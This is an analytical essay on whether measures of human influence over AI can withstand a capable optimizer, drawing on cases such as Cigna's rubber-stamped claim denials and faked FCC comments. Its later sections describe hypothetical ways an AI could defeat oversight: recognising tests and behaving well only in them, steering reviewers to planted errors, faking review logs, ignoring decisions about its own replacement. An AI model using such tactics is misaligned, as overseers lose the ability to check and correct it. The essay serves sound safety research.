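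### Claims denied at 1.2 seconds each

American rules expect a doctor to examine a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes how Cigna met this requirement. A system called PxDx compared each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. When the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a doctor signed the refusal, usually in a large batch and without opening the patient's file.

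The journalists, from the news organisation ProPublica, relied on internal company records and interviews with former employees. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours.

Patients could appeal, but an internal document estimated that only 5% would. For the rest, the doctor's review was the only human check before they received the bill.

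Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it applied to around 50 inexpensive tests and procedures, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. This answers some of the criticism, since a doctor may have little to add when a claim fails because of a mismatched code, and wrongly refusing a cheap test does less harm than wrongly refusing surgery. But it doesn't explain what the signature was for. If the decision needed medical judgement, 1.2 seconds was too short, and if it didn't, the signature misled patients into thinking someone had exercised it.

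In July 2023, Cigna customers filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, finding those legally adequate without deciding whether they were true.

In 2024, California responded to the wider use of algorithms in health insurance decisions by passing a law that requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. The professional must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just sign the decision. An insurer could still comply badly by displaying the history for 1.2 seconds, so enforcement would depend on somebody checking how doctors used it.

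### From presence to effectiveness

The EU's AI Act goes further in the same direction. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the change by asking what would happen if the human did nothing. Some processes would stop, because no decision can take effect without the human's contribution. Baum and Laux compare this human to a gate, and say many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring one. In other processes, the decision goes ahead unless the human intervenes, and they compare this human to a switch.

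A person acts as a switch if they have five minutes to cancel an automatic payment, and as a gate if the payment cannot go out without their approval. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate "however routine", so Cigna's doctors would qualify. An alert person who understands a switch and is ready to use it may protect people better than a tired person who approves every request at a gate, even though a gate sounds safer.

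Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some uses of remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

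No court has yet applied these duties. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 also doesn't ensure that overseers will use their ability to oversee a system. A provider can supply clear explanations and a stop button, but an employer can then give the overseer four hundred cases an hour, leaving little time to use them. Baum and Laux stress that effective oversight usually requires people to be in the right position in the process, but that this is not enough because they also need the capacity, information and authority to use that position.

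They add that two reviewers in the same position may form their judgements differently. A radiologist who studies a scan alongside the software's findings can compare those findings with her own reading. A surgeon who sees the patient's organs through a computer-generated overlay relies partly on the system to form his judgement, so he may have no independent way to notice if the overlay is wrong. An auditor who checks only whether the surgeon has authority to overrule the software would miss this dependence.

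For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, providers assess their own compliance before selling the system. Regulators can investigate afterwards, and existing practice under data protection law suggests what they might look for. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warns organisations that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. It also suggests a planted-error test it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading data to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the system.

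A company that runs the test on itself can inflate its results by planting errors that are easy to spot or by warning its staff, so an outside regulator would have to choose the errors and their timing. Experiments with reviewers suggest that many organisations would do badly.

### Consent banners

Websites ask visitors to respond to cookie banners many times a day, and unlike employees and doctors, visitors are not paid for their reviewing. Under EU law, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores most tracking data on the visitor's device. Consent must be a clear, active choice, and since a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice, a pre-ticked box does not count. Websites that depend on advertising have a strong interest in getting visitors to consent.

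*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners from the five most popular suppliers on 680 of the UK's most visited websites. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimum conditions: consent was explicit, refusing everything was as easy as accepting everything, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or continuing to browse as consent, and more than half had optional boxes already ticked.

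They also ran an experiment in which 40 people saw different banners while browsing. Moving the refuse button from the first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Visitors had the same options in both cases, and their records of consent would have looked identical. The designer of the layout decided the choice for more than a fifth of them, much as a person who sets the order of votes can decide the result. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. With only 40 participants, these figures are rough, but the effect of hiding the button is too large to dismiss.

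Regulators have since pushed websites to make it easier to refuse cookies. In January 2022 the French authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google added a "reject all" button across Europe that year.

But a visible button is useful only if it works. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used software to click through the notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and record which cookies the sites set. Among sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data anyway after the visitor said no. The software could only estimate each cookie's purpose, so some of these sites may have complied, and others may have been badly configured. But if a site collects data after a refusal, the visitor's veto is only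 nominal, whatever the cause. These violations are harder to find than the ones Nouwens and colleagues could see in the banner, because someone has to refuse and then check what happened, which ordinary visitors almost never do.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and received more than 22 million comments. After a years-long investigation, the New York Attorney General's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

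About 8.5 million of these came from a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. The campaign spent $4.2 million on comments, mostly through marketing firms that were supposed to sign up real supporters by offering them things like gift cards. Nearly all of these firms instead made up the responses and attached them to the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

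The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though they said the campaign's organisers had ignored clear warning signs. The fraud could happen without anyone ordering it because the organisers paid for a number of comments, and the contractors found it cheaper to copy names from a list than to persuade people. An AI that delegates work to other systems under a numerical target could produce the same result without planning to deceive anyone.

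The fake comments may not have changed the decision. The FCC, which repealed the rules in December 2017, said it weighed legal and economic arguments, not the number of comments on each side. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Ryan Singel, 2018) found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 comments with unique wording opposed repeal. People who write their own comments are unlikely to be typical of the public, and an agency is not supposed to decide by majority vote. Still, if almost unanimous original comments make no visible difference, the number of comments is a poor measure of public influence even when every comment is authentic.

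The 2017 fakes were fairly easy to detect because so many repeated the same text. Language models remove that clue. In a 2019 experiment, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments to a federal website about a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments on the proposal, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his so that it could discard them.

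A more recent case involved a real campaign. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area narrowly rejected proposed limits on gas-burning heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the opponents had used CiviClick, a platform that markets itself as AI-powered. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written to it. Three replies are too few to establish how many comments were sent without consent, or whether the comments changed the vote. But they show that investigators can find false comments by asking the people named, even when nothing in the text looks suspicious.

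### Conversations that people rate highly

Developers of AI assistants often count how many users say they liked an answer, which is a simpler measure than consent or comments. No law makes user satisfaction a measure of human influence, but a company could easily defend its product by pointing to satisfied users who are free to leave.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested how closely satisfaction and influence are related. They used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might reduce users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote an entire personal message to a partner, which the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in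 a thousand, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than usual. But approval was lower than usual where the conversation contained signs that users had acted on a judgement or message that was not their own, and some users expressed regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

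This gives some support to the assumption in Oberman's model of an adviser that reliance raises approval. It also suggests that ratings can be collected too early. Users who rate a conversation when it ends have not yet sent the message or seen its effect, so their ratings don't reflect the regret that would lower the score.

The evidence is limited because most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The classifier assessed potential harm from the text alone, with no information about what happened to users afterwards, and it could have misclassified warm support as manipulation. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, though the finding is unfavorable to its product. Most highly rated conversations were probably just helpful, so a high rating is not itself a sign of harm. But a minimum satisfaction rating would let most of the severe cases through.

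### How the gaps came to light

In each of these cases, someone with access to outside evidence eventually checked the measure against it. Uber's drivers had a legal right to demand their data, and a court expected Uber to explain itself. ProPublica had documents and former employees willing to talk. Researchers could visit websites and record the cookies, and the New York Attorney General could force contractors to hand over their emails.

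The evidence often took years to appear. The report on the FCC comments came more than three years after the repeal, and Cigna had used PxDx for about a decade before ProPublica wrote about it. These cases also don't show how common token involvement is, because they leave out organisations that hid it better and those where a reviewer did the job well.

The organisations were also fairly clumsy. Cigna recorded how many seconds its doctors took, and the marketing firms reused the same text millions of times. Most stopped looking for ways to comply once they found an easy one. An AI that searched for longer and also kept the records could log five minutes of reading for a claim that a doctor had approved in one second.

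## Could an influence measure withstand a capable optimizer?

A measure can work well until someone has a reason to manipulate it, as when a child who wants to miss school holds a thermometer against a lamp. Sign-off shares and comment counts failed in a similar way, mostly against people who were not trying very hard. If a capable AI must keep human influence above a floor, the measure of influence has to be accurate for the specific policy the AI picks. Accuracy on most policies is much easier to achieve, but it doesn't help if the AI picks one of the exceptions.

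In the notation of the original rule, the requirement is

> for every π in Π: if M(π) ≥ t, then T(π) ≥ τ

where τ (tau) is the lowest level of effective influence that the designers will accept. A measure that meets this condition is adversarially robust. An auditor might study 1,000 companies where nobody was trying to game the signature count, and find that it tracked real influence in 999 of them. That would make it a good measure for auditors, but a useless floor for an AI that could copy the remaining company.

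Robustness always depends on Π, the set of policies available to the AI. A more capable successor has more policies to choose from, so the guaranteed minimum of T can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. Removing abilities from the AI can leave the minimum unchanged or raise it. A measure that rejects every policy meets the condition but is worthless, so a useful floor must leave the AI at least one policy worth running.

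Some definitions of power already have this worst-case form. Oberman counts only what a person can secure no matter what an adviser tells her, and links the idea to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom. In Pettit's view, being subject to another's arbitrary will is a loss of freedom even if the other never uses that power. A drawback is that such a measure also penalizes helpful advisers.

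### Reversing decisions at random

The most direct way to measure effective influence is to change people's decisions and see what happens. In an intervention test, a company picks some of the board's decisions at random, reverses them, and checks whether the outcomes change to match. An AI that ignores refusals fails this test. So does one that brings the same terms back under another name, if the testers wait long enough to see it.

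If the AI ignores a share p of decisions, the chance that 300 random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is about 5%, so 300 clean tests show with 95% confidence that the AI ignores no more than about 1% of decisions. But an AI could obey the board on everything except one type of decision, such as whether to replace the AI. If that type makes up one decision in 1,000, the chance that none of the 300 tests touches it is

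> 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Testers would need about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including a type of case that occurs once in 1,000. They can do better by sampling each important type separately, but they need a list of types that the AI can't get around by relabelling cases.

The tests are also expensive, because each one requires the company to carry out a decision that the board thinks is wrong. If a reversed contract costs £2,000 on average, 300 of them cost £600,000. No company will reverse its choice of factory site as a test, so the most important decisions will get the fewest tests.

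Simulated decisions take fewer resources than real ones, but an AI may be able to tell the two apart. *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has no reason to start manipulating until the testing is over. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models records of test sessions and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test session as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety framework lists awareness of evaluation and monitoring among the capabilities that could enable loss of control.

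Even imperfect recognition of tests makes the results unreliable. If an AI ignores the board in 10% of real cases but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them, each test has only a 0.5% chance of exposing it. The AI would then pass all 300 tests 22% of the time.

A real reversal is harder to recognise because it is a decision with actual effects. An AI that knows the directors well might still notice that an instruction is out of character, and the directors would have to hide their reason for giving it.

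Apart from the problem of recognition, the test doesn't check whether people understand what they are deciding. Random reversals show only that outcomes follow decisions. Directors who sign 400 contracts without reading them would pass, because reversing one of their signatures would stop that contract.

### Planting errors all year round

Planted errors cover part of that gap. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests using them to reveal rubber-stamping. To serve as a floor on human influence, the test would have to run permanently, and the AI would have to lose permission to work whenever reviewers caught too few of the errors.

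A small organisation would struggle to measure its reviewers' catch rate reliably. If it plants ten errors a month and reviewers catch nine, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Planting more errors gives a better estimate but uses up the reviewers' attention, which the test is supposed to protect.

A reply to Krueger's post agrees that such tests would find many failures, but objects that they focus on failures testers expect and can easily construct. The tests also miss institutional reasons for not acting. Staff may notice a problem but keep quiet because of liability, or report it to an organisation that responds too slowly. If reviewers flag 90% of bad contracts and the company stops 30% of those in time, it stops only 27% of all bad contracts, even though the reviewers' test result looks excellent.

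The company could let each test run further and count the planted contracts that would have taken effect. This would detect slow responses, and perhaps some effects of the fear of liability if the managers involved don't know it's a test.

A capable AI could defeat either version by pointing reviewers to the planted errors, if it can recognise them. It might, for example, add a helpful note about an unusual clause. The catch rate would go up, and reviewers would learn to look only where the AI points. Preventing this requires planted errors that resemble what this particular AI would write if it were trying to get something past the board. Humans may not be able to write such errors, and another AI that could would itself have to be trustworthy.

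### Judging people's power by goals the AI can't change

An AI could get around both reversed decisions and planted errors by changing what people want. One defence is to judge people's power by goals the AI cannot influence. Oberman uses the goals a person had at the start, and Heitzig and Potham use a long list of goals they might have.

In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, Max Harms (2024), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to write a formula that measures corrigibility, meaning how readily an AI accepts correction from the people it answers to. He warns that the formula is surely wrong, and says that finding a simple concept people can point to matters more than training an AI on a precise formula.

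His formula compares how well things turn out, by a person's own values, when she acts on those values and when she acts on values drawn at random. In his example, a queen rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

| The queen's servants | Average value of her meals | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31 |
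| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 57 |
| Read her face and always bring her favourite | 80 | 0 |

In the first two rows, orders drawn at random would get her meals worth 13.3 on average, and her power is the difference. In the last row she would get pizza whatever she ordered, so her orders have no effect. A measure of influence should likewise show that the board has no effect on an AI that predicts its decisions perfectly but ignores what it actually decides.

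But the formula has a serious flaw. It uses cases where the order and the face disagree to separate the effect of orders from the effect of face-reading. Servants who can see both could bring what she orders when the two disagree and something revolting when the two agree.

Suppose her favourite is equally likely to be pizza or cake, and is worth 10 to her. The other dish is worth 0 and a spoiled meal −100. The formula draws two sets of values at random. If they are the same, any servants score 0. If they differ, obedient servants score 10 − 0 = 10, while the perverse ones score 10 − (−100) = 110, because the formula compares her order with a case in which everyone gets spoiled food.

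| Servants | Score by the formula | What she gets when she orders what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 5 | Her favourite |
| Perverse | 55 | A spoiled meal |

People nearly always order what they want, so the perverse servants would spoil nearly every meal. An AI that maximized the score would act like those servants. Requiring a minimum score wouldn't help, since the perverse servants would meet any minimum that the obedient ones meet.

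Harms published the flaw the following year and advised keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. He had found the flaw by accident while working on a toy problem. As far as he knew, no reader had noticed it, though few people had checked the mathematics closely. The formula gave sensible answers in the cases he had thought of but failed at the policy with the highest score, which is the one an optimizer looks for.

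Harms's full measure also discourages the AI from changing people's minds. It multiplies the increase in a person's power by the similarity between the values she would have with the AI and without it. If a conversation about philosophy would raise the increase in power from 10 to 12 but lower the similarity from 1 to 0.8, the product falls to 9.6 and the AI keeps quiet. Harms concedes that this blocks changes people would welcome on reflection. It also stops the AI from protecting someone against manipulation by others, because the manipulation would have succeeded without the AI, so preventing it lowers the similarity.

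Freezing people's goals takes away some of the control it is meant to protect. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and they count being unable to change a goal as one way of losing control. A board that is allowed to judge the AI only by last year's strategy has lost some control, even if the AI carries out that strategy perfectly.

Harms suggested comparing values only over a short step, as if the AI had paused for a moment. That leaves much more room for growth, but also some room for slow manipulation. An AI allowed to reduce the similarity by 0.1% a day can reduce it by about 31% in a year.

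### Taking the lowest of several scores

When every measure has gaps, designers can calculate several and require the lowest to stay above the floor. Here are invented scores for the contract-writing AI, each out of 100:

| Policy | Signatures | Outcomes follow reversed decisions | Planted errors caught | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors review every draft | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Directors sign unread | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
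| Directors sign unread, and the AI points out planted errors | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Unread signing averages 65, which might pass, but its lowest score reveals the problem. The final policy passes because one trick raises its only low score.

How much protection several measures give depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of three measures overrates 1% of policies, and their errors are independent, all three overrate only one policy in a million. If they share a weakness that affects one policy in 1,000, such as relying on logs that the AI writes, all three overrate at least one policy in 1,000. A fourth measure based on the same logs adds very little protection.

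There is a cost in good policies too. If each measure independently rejects 10% of acceptable policies by mistake, the three together reject 27%.

A less drastic version gives low scores extra weight without letting the very lowest decide. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one from a game in which an adversary may shift probability towards bad outcomes but pays for doing so:

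> score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

r is a possible value of the quantity being scored, and β sets how much the adversary has to pay. If r is equally likely to be 10 or 0, the plain average is 5. The formula gives 3.8 when β is 10 and 0.7 when β is 1, and approaches the worst case, 0, as β shrinks.

Language-model training uses related methods, and *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) lists combining several reward models among the techniques that reduce over-optimization. But uncertainty can protect people only against errors that somebody considered possible. If every measure gives the final policy in the table a score of 95 with no uncertainty, the adversary in the formula has no lower score to choose.

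### Choosing at random from good plans

Designers could also leave the measure as it is and limit how hard the AI searches. One such design is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced as more error-tolerant than an AI that maximizes its objective. A quantilizer starts with plans from a trusted source, such as those experienced purchasing managers would make. It ranks them by U and picks one at random from the top share q.

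No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the managers, so if q is 10%, the limit is ten times. Suppose one in 2,000 of the managers' plans would shut out the board and the scores follow a bell curve.

| Share q | Highest possible chance of shutting out the board | Average score, in standard deviations above the managers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates the managers) | 0.05% | 0 |
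| 10% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 5% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 3.4 |

Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds only 0.7 standard deviations to performance but makes the worst case ten times worse. So a designer who accepts slightly lower profits gets much more safety. This works even if nobody knows which plans are bad, as long as bad plans are rare.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of expected harm. If the managers' plans do at most £1,000 of unmeasured harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 10% does at most £10,000 on average. No other way of choosing among the managers' plans gives a better worst-case guarantee. This assumes that whatever U leaves out can add only a limited benefit. If it could be enormously good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

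Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. They did better than fully optimizing systems, which gamed the scores, but they clearly beat imitation in only one task, with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The tested programs learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the real quantilizer.

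The limit also gets much weaker over a series of choices. An AI that makes ten choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among the managers. To keep the original limit, the AI has to choose the whole sequence at once, but nobody has records of many ten-year plans to choose from. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

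The trusted source may not deserve the trust. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines a related method, keeping a trained model close to a reference model, and finds that this ensures cheating is rare only if the reference model rarely cheats. Likewise, an AI that stays close to existing practice will preserve token sign-off where that is already normal, as it was at Cigna.

Staying close to a safe starting policy can also block real improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a penalty that would rank a genuinely better policy above both the safe starting policy and one that exploited the score. One set-up had ten training runs in each of four small simulated games. A suitable penalty existed in every run of one game and in no run of the other three. In those three, the exploiting policy scored so high that any penalty strong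 enough to rule it out also ruled out the better policy.

### Asking the AI who is in control

An AI that evades a floor may well know it is doing so. To write a summary that the directors will sign, it may have to predict what they will notice, and therefore what they will miss. If people could access this knowledge, they could ask whether a contract would have been different if the directors had understood clause 14, and use the answer as the measure.

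In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know the diamond is gone, while the people watching see nothing wrong.

Suppose engineers train a second program, a reporter, to read the AI's internal workings and answer questions about the vault. They can reward correct answers only when they know the truth themselves. A reporter that passes on the AI's information about the vault would score perfectly in that training, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when people are wrong, and the engineers have no correct answers to train on in those cases.

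If used to measure influence, the second reporter would report that the directors are in control whenever they would think so themselves, which is no better than asking them how much control they feel they have.

This approach still has an advantage over counting signatures. A more capable AI gets better at faking signatures, but it also knows more about what is going on, so a reporter that could access this knowledge would improve along with the AI. Researchers don't have a reliable way to build such a reporter, and the failure of probing in the RLHF experiments is not encouraging. The AI may also lack the knowledge. If it learned by trial and error which summaries get signed, it may have no view about what the directors would have done if they had understood.

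### Rules that take judgment

So far the floor has been something a computer or an auditor could calculate, but developers mostly write their rules about human oversight in ordinary language. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI and explains why. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse it, but may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. A short list of absolute prohibitions backs this up, but most of the document relies on Claude's judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority and tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. Neither document contains a numerical threshold for human influence.

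A requirement stated in words can block tricks that its writers never thought of. An AI that has to offer the board a real choice of sites, and understands what people mean by that, won't list ten plots in one business park, even if no one has defined "similar". But competent readers will disagree about harder cases, and an auditor can't calculate whether the AI complied.

Preserving human influence also requires deciding whom the AI should defer to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It says that designing an AI that accepts legitimate correction but refuses misuse is an unsolved problem. The developer, the company that deploys an AI and the person using it may want different things, and the paper says that deciding whose wishes take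 priority is partly a question of governance.

The weak point for a floor is training. Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it, so developers have to reward behaviour that complies. A person or another model has to judge what complies, and those judgments become the new M. If the judges like responses that sound respectful of human authority, training will produce more of them. A rule in words can therefore be much better than a count if the AI cares about what the rule means, but it is about as easy to game if the AI has only learned what satisfies the judges.

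### Measuring influence without enforcing it

Krueger's doubts about having an AI optimize formal measures of power suggest another option, which is to calculate M without requiring the AI to keep it high. An AI that gains nothing from a high reading has no reason to fake one, so an imperfect measure can stay informative.

This works only if people respond carefully to the readings. If engineers retrain the AI every time the reading falls below t, they are imposing the floor again, with a delay. They can also corrupt the measure by using it to choose between versions, even if the AI does nothing. Suppose they build 20 versions and release the one with the highest reading. If real influence and measurement error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, that version's reading will be about 26 points above average, but only about 13 of those points will reflect real influence.

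*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about deciding when to stop improving a system. True quality may start to fall while the score is still rising, so the decision needs a separate, protected source of evidence. For an influence measure, auditors could keep one test out of training and out of the choice between versions. They should use it only occasionally to check the other tests, because every decision based on it makes it a little less independent.

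Monitoring also prevents nothing unless somebody sees the reading, believes it, and still has enough power to act. The institutional objection to planted-error tests applies here too, and gradual loss of influence would strengthen it, because the people who receive the warning would be losing the ability to respond.

### Requiring influence or instilling it

None of these measures is robust against every policy a sufficiently capable AI might find. Some researchers conclude that only an AI that values human influence for its own sake is safe, and that an AI with other goals will eventually get around any constraint.

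Harms takes a strong version of this position. *0. CAST*, the overview of his proposals, argues that training an AI to be corrigible as one goal among many is probably a bad idea. He expects the other goals to give it reasons to resist correction, and eventually to override its corrigibility. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an AI with the single objective of helping particular people to guide and correct it. If such an AI didn't speak their language, it would learn it, so that they could tell it what it was doing wrong. It would have no reason to look for the easiest way around a floor on their influence, because it would be trying to provide that influence.

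Harms's own formula failed, which shows how hard this is. Developers have to instil the value through a training signal, which can contain the same errors as a floor, and an AI that maximizes a mistaken idea of human influence may take that mistake much further than an AI that only has to reach a threshold. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. Harms has become more pessimistic too. He compares the task to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise, which may stop before the fault is fixed. A mechanic can check the repair by driving the car, but testing a very powerful AI by running it might be catastrophic.

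A corrigible AI would also serve whoever was allowed to correct it, so someone still has to decide who that will be. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which tries to construct goals that accept updates, warns that people could use the updates to serve narrow private interests.

Defenders of imperfect floors can accept most of this and still argue that a floor doesn't have to be unbeatable to be useful. Suppose the AI gains 9 points a month by evading the board and loses 100 if caught. If tests have a 10% chance of catching an evasion each month, evading loses 1 point a month on average, so the AI does better by complying. In the earlier cost model, too, making fakery harder raised real influence without eliminating fakery. Designers can sometimes remove a method of evasion, for example by having someone else write the summaries. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes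 that hard limits of this kind can be more direct than penalties.

But the deterrent depends on how well the AI avoids detection. If a better model recognises most of the tests and its monthly risk of being caught falls to 1%, it gains 8 points a month by evading the floor. Embedded Agency suggests that simple measurement errors do damage even under weak optimization, while adversarial failures like this one tend to appear only when the search is powerful. A floor may therefore have an excellent record until the search is powerful enough to defeat it.

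Much of the disagreement is about what happens after the first successful evasion. A board that discovers a year of bad contracts can cancel some of them, change the test and replace the AI, so an imperfect floor is well worth having for that company. If the AI also runs the audits and communications that people would need to notice and respond, they may get no chance to repair the floor, and the AI's original aims matter much more. The two approaches are compatible. Developers who try to instil respect for human influence will need to check whether they succeeded, and reversed decisions and planted errors are among the few tests that could reveal a failure.
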